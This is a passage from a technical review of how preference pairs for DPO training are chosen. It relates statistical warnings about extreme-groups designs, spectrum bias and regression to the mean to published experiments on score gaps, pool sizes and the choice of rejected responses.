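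The selection does not change how the second variable depends on the first. A rise of 1 in the first still goes with an average rise of 0.30 in the second, with the same scatter around the line. But the first variable now varies more, so it accounts for a larger share of the variation in the second, and the correlation rises:

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.30 \times 1.323}{\sqrt{0.91 + 0.09 \times 1.75}} = 0.38$$

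The share of variance explained rises from 9% to 15%. Keeping only the outer 10% at each end would raise the correlation to 0.49. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, concludes that researchers should not generalize these standardized effects to the population or include them in meta-analyses. The slope remains usable if the relation is linear.

Choosing the best and worst of five responses is close to following the 27% rule. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen responses' scores have 1.80 times the variance of all scores, so a feature that correlates 0.30 with the score across all of a policy's responses correlates 0.39 with it among the responses in the pairs.

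Developers seldom report that correlation. They more often report pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a reward model or a policy's implicit reward puts in the right order, and selection inflates it in the same way. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards correlate 0.6 with the scorer's numbers among responses to the same prompt. They will then match the scorer's ordering on 70% of random pairs, 87% of best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five and 99% of those from pools of 64. They will match it on only 60% of pairs whose scores are half a standard deviation apart. Because the policy is the same in every case, an accuracy of 87% or 99% is little evidence of what it has learned unless the developer also reports how the pairs were chosen.

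### Spectrum bias in medical tests

A diagnostic test tried on only the very sick and the very healthy looks more accurate than it is in ordinary patients, an effect doctors call spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases are a matter of degree, and that a test with some measurement error mainly misclassifies people near the diagnostic cutoff. A study that includes few such people therefore finds few errors. In their simulations, where 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) was 85% and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) was 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, the figures were 98% and 99%.

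Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on real blood samples in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. Early in the pandemic, laboratories had validated antibody tests on patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and on blood stored from before the virus existed. Einhauser and colleagues instead used 856 people from a population study in the German county of Tirschenreuth, and compared each antibody test with a slower laboratory assay that measured whether the blood could neutralize the virus. They then removed the 241 people whose neutralization values were neither clearly negative nor clearly positive, and repeated the analysis on the other 615.

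The sensitivity of one commercial test, made by YHLO, rose from 85.3% in the full group to 95.9% without the borderline cases. Its specificity hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.5%. The sensitivity of every other test rose too, and the results without borderline cases came close to what the manufacturers had advertised. This is strong evidence because both analyses used the same tests and blood samples, and the researchers had fixed the exclusion rule in advance and applied it only once.

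Comparisons between different studies give less consistent results. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyzed 487 studies and found that the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity, was 4.9 times as high when researchers compared severe cases with healthy people. But only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out the four studies with the most artificial control groups made no material difference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* found the reverse, with a sensitivity of 89% in studies that used healthy controls and 95% in those that used people with other diseases. The studies being compared also differed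 in their patients and equipment, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of dropping the middle the way Einhauser and colleagues did. They do suggest that the size of the effect may vary.

For preference pairs, the cutoff is the point where two responses are equally good. Best-versus-worst selection removes most pairs near that point, and a threshold on the score gap removes nearly all the rest. If the held-out pairs are built the same way as the training pairs, they resemble the manufacturers' validation samples.

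### What the middle would have shown

Comparing two extreme groups gives only two points, so it can't show whether the second variable rises and then falls, or levels off halfway. Preacher and colleagues advise against the design whenever a researcher can't rule out such a curve.

Preference pairs can go wrong in both of these ways. Suppose a policy's worst responses average one caveat because they are curt, its middling ones average five, and its best ones average one because they commit to an answer. Pairing the best responses with the worst doesn't directly train the policy to use fewer caveats, but pairing the best with middling ones would. Or suppose the worst responses misread the question while the middling and best ones all read it correctly. Nearly every best-versus-worst pair then trains the policy to read the question correctly, which it usually does already.

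The omission matters because many of the policy's outputs score in the middle. Responses between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the score make up half of the policy's outputs, but only 24% of the responses in best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five. Both members of a pair come from that range only when all five samples do, which happens 3% of the time, compared with 25% for two random responses.

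*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of how reward models learn from best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs. In its framework, learning from limited data depends on the margin between the compared responses and the connectivity of the comparisons, which is roughly how well they link different responses to one another. Larger pools of responses widen the margin but leave middling responses with fewer connections to the rest.

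### Extreme scores and scorer error

Some researchers drop the middle because they think scores there are less reliable. Preacher and colleagues tested this idea on an imaginary 15-item questionnaire, defining reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reliability was 0.81 for the whole population, 0.42 in the middle half and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Merging the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, but only because the distance between the groups counts as real variation. The questionnaire was no better at telling people apart within either group.

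A scorer can have the same weakness. It may correctly rank the best response above the worst but be unreliable at telling the best from the second-best. A rubric with several demanding items could separate excellent answers well. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models learn from typical outputs, so it assumes only that they are accurate on samples from the reference policy as a whole, whereas best-versus-worst selection relies on their accuracy at the two extremes.

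Selecting on a noisy score also produces regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on one occasion tend to have less extreme scores on the next, because luck contributed to their first scores. In *Some examples of regression towards the mean*, Bland and Altman (1994) describe the same effect when the second measurement is of a different variable, and the effect is larger when the two variables are weakly correlated. *Regression to the mean* (2005) adds that it becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose scores on two occasions correlated 0.80. Of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time, only 69% were in the same quarter the second time.

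Suppose two runs of the same judge model correlate 0.8 among responses to a prompt. If the first run's scores are used to pick the best and worst of five responses, the average gap between them will be 2.33 standard deviations in that run and 1.86 in the second. The difference of 0.47 comes from error in the first run, which raised the chosen response's score and lowered the rejected one's. Averaging several runs, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces this error.

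Averaging scores across runs won't remove an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always overrates answers with headings, the two runs will agree and the gap will seem reliable, but the developer will have selected partly on headings. The developer can discover this only by using a scorer without the same bias. In synthetic tests, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scoring response was the best policy as long as the score followed the true reward, but that the policy's performance collapsed once the score became exploitable.

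### How training differs from estimation

An inflated correlation is an error in a study meant to describe an existing relation. A developer training a model may not care whether the data exaggerate a contrast, as long as the model improves. For training, the slope matters more than the correlation, and selection does not change the slope, which is why pool size made no difference to the direction of learning in the joint-normal case.

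Strong contrast also makes the labels more reliable, as Pace and colleagues argued. If the scorer's ratings correlate 0.6 with true quality, 30% of random pairs are labeled wrongly, compared with 13% of best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five. Developers can reasonably prefer the cleaner pairs for training, even though evaluators have reason to be suspicious of high accuracy on them.

The model's distribution of responses also shifts during training. A policy that learned to match the best of five samples would produce responses averaging the 83rd percentile of its old distribution, so the chosen responses would no longer be unusual, and the rejected ones would be even rarer than before. The warning about leaving out middling responses therefore applies more to the rejected response than to the chosen one. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that a rejected response about two standard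 deviations below the mean works better than the worst one.

The argument that comparing only extremes saves resources carries over only in part. Preacher and colleagues distinguish the extreme-groups design from what they call post hoc subgrouping, in which a researcher measures everyone on both variables and then discards the middle. Post hoc subgrouping saves nothing and usually lowers statistical power, but it is still common. For example, *Ego-Tucking*, a 2026 study of young people in China, applied the 27% rule to participants whose questionnaire scores had already been collected.

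A developer who has sampled and scored five responses to a prompt has a reason to train on only the most informative pairs, because training on more pairs takes more computing time. But counting the words or bullet points in all five responses takes almost no time, so the developer has little reason to measure how features relate to the score using only the best and worst responses.

Preacher and colleagues' firmest advice is never to reduce extreme scores to "high" and "low". DPO always does this because it ignores the size of the score gap, so in this respect preference training is worse off than studies that compare only extremes.

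### Remedies

Most of the statisticians' remedies have a counterpart for preference pairs.

| Statistical warning | Form it takes in preference pairs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated standardized effects | High accuracy on best-versus-worst pairs | Measure accuracy on random pairs from the same pools |
| Spectrum bias | Held-out pairs with few close calls | Report accuracy separately for small and large score gaps |
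| Hidden non-linearity | Features that peak or level off among middling responses | Plot each feature against the score for every response in the pool |
| Doubtful reliability | A top-ranked response that may not be the best | Average several scores, or rescore the top few responses |
| Regression to the mean | A score gap made up partly of scorer error | Rescore the chosen pairs with a different scorer |
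| Reducing scores to two groups | Training that ignores the size of the gap | Use a loss that takes the gap into account |

Preacher and colleagues recommend using the full range of data by default. A developer who has kept only the extreme pairs can invert the formula for $r'$ to recover the original 0.30 from the observed 0.38. A slope in plain units, such as "each extra point from the judge goes with 40 more words", needs no such correction if the relation is linear, because it is the same in the full pool and in the extremes. A figure such as "length predicts the label in 76% of pairs" changes with the size of the pool.

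To account for regression to the mean, Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends selecting people on one baseline measurement and analyzing another, preferably from a different occasion so that the errors are less correlated. For response pairs, this means choosing the pair with one scorer and checking it with another, ideally from a different model family.

Without a second scorer, a developer can at least correct the score gap for random error, though not for other kinds of error. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods in health research, describes formulas that shrink an observed value toward the mean according to the correlation between two measurements. The LLM-jp-4 recipe requires a gap of at least 2 points for helpfulness pairs. With a correlation of 0.8 between scoring runs, a 2-point gap would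 shrink to 1.6.

Missing-data methods can help when people check only some of the pairs. Chen and Fouladi (2022), in *Correcting bias in extreme groups design using a missing data approach*, point out that whether data for the middle group are missing depends only on the screening score, which the researcher has for everyone. Standard statistical methods can use those scores to remove the bias from studying only the extremes. A developer who pays annotators to judge only the best and worst responses also has the scorer's numbers for the rest, and could use them to estimate how well the scorer tracks human judgment across the whole pool. The estimate would still depend on an assumption about how scores relate to human judgment in the middle, where annotators haven't judged any responses.

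Researchers can also oversample the extremes while keeping some of the middle. Preacher and colleagues describe this as a milder form of the design that keeps much of the gain in power and leaves some data for detecting a curved relationship. The equivalent for preference training is a dataset of mostly best-versus-worst pairs with some pairs of middling responses. The scorer will mislabel a larger share of the middling pairs, so the right proportion depends on how accurately it ranks responses of similar quality.

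## How far apart the two responses should be

A wide score gap makes the label on a pair more likely to be right, but the widest gap in a large pool may come from a response that is broken rather than merely bad. Several groups have trained models on narrow and wide pairs to find out which effect matters more. Most of their results fit one pattern, although they seem contradictory at first. Results improve quickly as the gap grows from very narrow, then level off, and get worse only when the rejected response comes from the extreme bottom of a large pool.

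### Pools of up to 400 responses

Xiao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of score position. They used four models: a version of Llama-3-8B and of Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves, and the developer's "Instruct" version of each. Each model wrote up to 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. The researchers reported the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins after a statistical adjustment for the length of its answers.

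They first paired the best response with the worst, while increasing the number of responses in the pool. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with the average score gap we would expect if scores are normally distributed.

| Pool size | Expected score gap (standard deviations) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 23.75% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 31.86% |
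| 5 | 2.33 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.73 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 4.64 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 5.93 | 42.01% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first five samples, and results start to get worse somewhere between 20 and 60. The fine-tuned Mistral model also declined as the sample pools grew. The fine-tuned Llama model fluctuated without improving, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined.

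Xiao and colleagues then chose pairs by position in the score distribution. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 scores. They picked the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest- and highest-scoring ones. These seven positions allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response scores higher. They trained each of four models on each pairing, which produced 84 policies.

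Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, which the paper describes as about three points better than the conventional method of pairing the best and worst of five responses. The advantage is five points over pairing the best and worst of the same 200 responses. Pairs that were too close together did much worse, with μ + 2σ and μ + σ giving a win rate of only 34.63%.

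A smaller set of runs with 400 samples shows more clearly how the win rate depends on the rejected response. With the highest-scoring response always chosen, the win rate was 42.0% when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, 49.1% at μ − 2σ, 48.3% at μ − σ, 48.2% at μ, 42.3% at μ + σ and 28.4% at μ + 2σ. The paper calls μ − 2σ crucial, but these figures suggest that any rejected response between the mean and two standard deviations below it works about as well, and that the very worst response and those nearly as good as the best are poorer choices.

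### What is wrong with the worst response

Narrow pairs fail partly because the scorer mislabels more of them. Suppose again that a scorer's ratings correlate 0.6 with true quality. It labels 70% of pairs correctly when the two scores are one standard deviation apart, and 98% when they are four apart. Widening the gap further barely improves label accuracy, so any harm from using extreme responses can outweigh the gain.

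In a pool of 200 responses with normally distributed scores, only four or five score below μ − 2σ. Moving the rejected response from the minimum to μ − 2σ therefore replaces the worst response with roughly the fifth-worst, yet it improved the win rate by five points. The harm probably came mostly from the bottom 2% or so of responses.

Rare failures such as refusals and repetition loops would fit that description. As calculated earlier, they can be the worst response in nearly every pool of 200 even at 2% of samples. Choosing the response that scores closest to μ − 2σ avoids them. Suppose 98% of responses have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the other 2% are broken and score −6. The overall mean is then −0.12 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so μ − 2σ is −2.72. The response closest to that score is an ordinary bad answer.

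Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation. The paper's eight appendices include no analysis of what the lowest-scoring responses contain. Reading a few dozen of those responses might have shown whether the explanation is correct.

Their own explanation is overfitting. Best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they plotted, but not the best win rate. In an appendix, they argue that the gap between the best and worst of $n$ scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the loss term $\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ saturates and the training signal fades. But this derivation puts the scorer's numbers into the DPO loss, which contains only the implicit margin. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the score gap by itself does not affect a pair's initial weight.

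A weaker version of the argument could still be right, because the weights of easily distinguished pairs shrink sooner. The low training loss is consistent with this. However, shrinking weights better explain why a run stops improving than why it ends up five points worse.

The policy may also have moved too far. Xiao and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for all of a model's pairings, and β was only 0.01 for three of the four models, which allows a lot of movement. Wider pairs give a larger first update, so best-versus-worst pairs might have needed a lower learning rate. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because the expected gap between the best of 200 and μ − 2σ is only about 14% smaller than that between the best and the worst.

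The paper also reports runs with rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, which reached 44.1% and 43.6%, about the same as using the minimum. These runs add little evidence because most normally distributed pools of 200 contain no response below μ − 3σ, so the closest response is usually the minimum itself and the datasets are nearly the same.

### Growing the pool for the chosen response only

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to use the best of all $n$ responses as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. Results also improved and then leveled off with a second reward model, Skywork.

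They describe the worst of five as a proxy for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it averages μ − 1.16σ, which is much higher, but the 400-sample results suggest the difference hardly matters. The rule also limits the damage from rare faults. If 2% of responses had a fault that always ranked them last, they would be the rejected response in 10% of pairs, however large $n$ became.

Sampling 400 responses instead of five raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only about one to four points. With 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the one at μ − 2σ and reached 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts. *SimPO* had already reported 48.2% and 35.2% on the same benchmarks for ordinary DPO on the best and worst of five. Xiao and colleagues' run with five samples reached 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2.

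### Improving the chosen response or worsening the rejected one

A larger pool of responses makes the best one better and the worst one worse at the same time, so we can't tell which change matters. Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. They started from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training. For each prompt, they used five responses from a mix of models, which a reward model ranked as best, high, medium, low and worst.

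On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best while keeping the worst response as the rejected one raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Making the rejected response worse, from high to worst, while keeping the best response as the chosen one raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. Improving the chosen response also helped more on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, where the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points. The best-versus-worst pairs still had the highest AlpacaEval score in every series, so these results don't support using a milder rejected response when there are five responses to choose from.

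A second experiment changed the gap but kept the chosen responses the same. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. When the gap stayed roughly constant and the chosen responses improved by two or three points, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Per reward-model point, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while widening the gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of better chosen responses, because keeping the gap constant meant that the rejected responses improved too.

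These figures are averages of three runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this area. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairs performed similarly on several tasks.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues almost the opposite, that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when it could have written a better answer than either.

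Geng and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a surface feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. They built pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model only to imitate the three-heading responses lowered its average to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, it hardly changed, at 6.1.

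DPO had trained the model to add more headings, but not to stop at any particular number. The preferred response had only one more heading than the other, but this was true in every pair. A narrow gap between the two responses therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning surface features.

The main experiments used real differences in ability between models. Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues. They took the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model about as capable as the policy, and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. No judge compared the responses. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, raised it to 63.0. AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks, accounts for about a third of the improvement from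 57.2 to 63.4 and most of the small lead over the official data.

To test the effect of the size of the difference, they trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating difference up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained, using a stronger one added little.

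Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the policy worse than it started. In each pairing, the two responses were close in quality and far better than anything the policy would write, and training made both less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behavior. The developers of Olmo 3, a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, had a related problem. When they drew candidates only from strong models, there was too little contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

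Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner. The student and its two teachers are linear classifiers, each represented by a vector of $d$ numbers, and a teacher is more accurate the closer its vector's direction is to the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. That difference always has a component in the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but random errors in high dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

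The proof depends on the teachers' errors being unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on similar text share many habits, so this may not hold. The result also covers only accuracy. A student could become more accurate and still pick up a teacher's frequent use of headings, because the theorem does not rule out changes that leave accuracy unaffected.

### Reasoning and wrong answers

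Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on math problems, taking every rejected response from a weak 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from progressively stronger models. A judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. As the chosen responses came from stronger models, the average gap in step coherence (whether each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

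This barely changed math scores, possibly because the model was already good at math. Scores on science questions and programming, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily. The leveling-off that Geng and colleagues saw may therefore come at different points for different abilities.

Lee and colleagues then varied whether the final answers were right. They used 3,500 problems and the responses of a single 4-billion-parameter model to build four datasets: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The policy scored about 71.1% on math before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after. Correct over incorrect did best, but even training the policy to prefer wrong answers to right ones produced a small gain.

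They conclude that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the answer. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it wasn't designed to make the chosen reasoning better than the rejected reasoning when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected answer was right. All four runs may instead have benefited from something they had in common, with ordering the pairs by correctness adding about one point at most. Geng and colleagues found a difference of similar size when they reversed their pairs. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2.

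Lee and colleagues also tried training on only the pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality. The 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps, out of 16,500, did about as well as the full set, within 0.65 points on hard math problems. Choosing pairs by their gap in step coherence gave the most consistent results. The researchers didn't compare these subsets with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so the results may show only that 5,000 pairs are enough.

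### Counting every difference, not only the score

Two pairs can have the same score gap and still differ greatly in how much else separates the responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the score gap, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other), and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. With the reward model Huang and Goyal used, average score gaps were between 0.01 and 0.04. In that range the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the gap, so in practice the measure is proportional to the score gap divided by the distance between the two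 texts. It is highest when a few changes make a response much better.

Across models trained on different datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Huang and Goyal then tested selecting the pair with the highest DCRM from the same pools of five responses, instead of pairing the best and worst. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, this reduced the average score gap by 15% and the average distance by about 24%, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the win rate rose only from 22.36% to 22.41%.

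Similarity alone is not enough, and nearly identical pairs can do harm, as in some safety training. Removing the score gap from the formula and picking the most similar responses lowered the LLaMA-2 win rate to 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it had before training. Removing only the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1% to 14.6%, so it isn't clear that the formula needs every term.

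The edit distance between two responses is at least the difference in their lengths, so a 600-token response and a 300-token one are at least 300 edits apart. Selecting for high DCRM therefore discourages pairs with very different lengths, which may explain some of its benefit.

Huang and Goyal also found that labeling pairs by their source can make a model worse. They paired responses from Gemma-2-9B with responses from the weaker Mistral-7B and always labeled Gemma's as better. Training on these pairs lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model labeled the same pairs, the score rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. The reward model's labels differed from the fixed labels about 30% of the time, and the two sources differed consistently in style, including how often they used emojis. Geng and colleagues paired models from a single family, and GPT-4o's judgments matched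 their size-based labels 80.5% of the time.

### Minimum gaps and random pairs

A minimum score gap is easier to apply than DCRM, and Tsai and colleagues tested how high to set it. They were reproducing Direct Nash Optimization, a method that in practice amounts to repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth and then rated all six from 0 to 6. The chosen response needed a rating of at least 5, and they varied the minimum gap between it and the rejected response from one point to five.

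| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen / rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate changed by only 2.4 points while the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. Each setting had one training run, and the standard error of a single AlpacaEval win rate is up to 1.9 points, so the table gives no reason to prefer a gap of three.

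The result doesn't show that the gap is irrelevant, either. Even when the minimum gap was one point, the average was 2.1 points on a seven-level scale, so none of the five datasets consisted mostly of narrow pairs. The number of updates also varied. At 32 pairs per update and one pass through the data, 1,815 pairs give fewer than 60 updates, while the largest dataset gives several thousand. That so few wide pairs did as well suggests that each helped far more than an average pair from the largest dataset. A fair test would use the same number of pairs for every minimum gap.

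Tsai and colleagues also varied the number of samples per prompt. The win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% with one, three, five or seven samples and showed no trend. However, every pool contained GPT-4o's response, so even a single sample could be paired with a strong chosen response. Removing GPT-4o's responses lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, but the unadjusted rate by less than one point.

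*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is worth choosing pairs carefully. It compared random pairs of the policy's own responses with an "active" method that picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest implicit margins. A judge labeled the pairs in both cases. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the model trained on actively selected pairs. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round.

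This result is less informative about best-versus-worst pairs than the title suggests, because active selection chose pairs for a wide implicit margin, not a wide score gap. Such a pair has little weight in training if the judge agrees with the policy's ordering, and a large weight if the judge disagrees. Neither case resembles a pair whose responses get clearly different scores from a separate scorer.

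Active selection prevented some failures. With Gemma-2B and a safety reward model, random selection cut benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. In one run of this kind, responses shrank from 206 characters to nothing by step 500 while the win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with a different reward model, it was active selection that led to a collapse, so it isn't a dependable safeguard.

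### Why the studies disagree

All seven studies trained policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so model size is unlikely to explain much of the variation in their results. The studies varied different factors over different ranges.

| Study | Source of the responses | What varied | Pairs or prompts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | The policy | Position among 200 scores | About 60,000 | Over 13 points on AlpacaEval |
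| Pan and colleagues | A mix of models | Rank of the rejected or chosen response | 41,633 | 2.9 or 10.7 points on AlpacaEval |
| Geng and colleagues | Two Qwen models | Sizes of the two models | Up to 271,000 | From a loss to a gain of 6.2 points over 11 benchmarks |
| Lee and colleagues | Two reasoning models | Strength of the chosen side | 16,500 | Little on math, steady gains on science and code |
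| Huang and Goyal | The policy or other models | Which pair to take from a pool | About 60,000 | Up to 4.5 points on AlpacaEval |
| Tsai and colleagues | The policy and GPT-4o | Minimum gap | 1,815 to 148,764 | 2.4 points on AlpacaEval |
| Oh and colleagues | The policy | Random or active selection | 10,000 | Random usually as good or better |

The studies seem to conflict most sharply over whether using the worst response does harm, and pool size accounts for the difference. Only Xiao and colleagues found harm, and only their pools were large enough for the worst response to be an oddity found once in hundreds of responses. Pan and colleagues took the worst of five and Tsai and colleagues had six candidates, and in pools that small the worst response is usually just a weak answer.

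The source of the responses matters as much. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ + σ worked poorly, whereas Pan and colleagues did well pairing the best response with the second-best. Many of the responses in Pan and colleagues' pools came from other models, some of them stronger than the policy, so making a good one more likely was useful whatever the rejected response was. When they trained the policy only to imitate the best responses, its win rate was 35.8%, almost as good as the 36.5% from DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. A policy that learns only from its own responses can already write the chosen one, so its training depends more on the contrast between the two responses.

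The choice of benchmarks helps explain why Pan and colleagues found the quality of the chosen responses so important and Geng and colleagues did not, even though both groups trained the same checkpoint. Pan and colleagues' large effects are on AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the answer it prefers. Those scores may reflect the style of the better chosen responses as well as their content. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, their UltraFeedback runs all scored between 78.6% and 80.8%, with no clear trend. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, math, code or following exact instructions.

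Different scorers use different scales, so a raw gap from one can't be applied to another. The gap of 0.55 on Geng and colleagues' scale is the difference between two models' average scores, and individual pairs vary widely around it. The minimum gap of 2 from GPT-4o, by contrast, applies to every pair. A gap measured in standard deviations within the pool can be carried over to another scorer, at least roughly.

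### Choosing N and the rejected response

For a developer whose policy writes all the candidates, this evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Sample about 50 responses to each of 100 prompts, score them, and read the lowest-scoring response in each pool. If many are refusals, loops or cut-off text, remove such responses before pairing, unless avoiding them is the purpose of the training.

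2. Start with N = 5 and pair the best response with the worst. Going from two samples to five brought the largest gains in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, and no study found that the worst of five was too extreme.

3. Spend any further sampling on the chosen response. Keep the rejected response as the worst of five random samples, and raise N only while a second scorer, one that took no part in the selection, also rates the chosen responses higher.

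4. Score some responses twice and set the minimum gap from the scorer's own noise. If two scoring runs correlate 0.8, random error in a score gap has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on a scale where the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 1. Requiring twice that, a gap of about 1.3, would discard roughly one pool of five in ten.

5. If the minimum gap removes most prompts, the candidates are too alike. Take the rejected responses from a weaker model in the same family, or the chosen ones from a stronger model, and have a scorer confirm the labels. Two models will also differ in habits that have nothing to do with quality, so these pairs need closer checking than pairs from a single model.

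6. Train a second model on best-versus-random pairs from the same pools, with the same number of pairs and updates. On AlpacaEval, a difference of less than about three points between two single runs is weak evidence, and in that case the cheaper recipe is the better choice.

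## Checking what separates chosen from rejected responses

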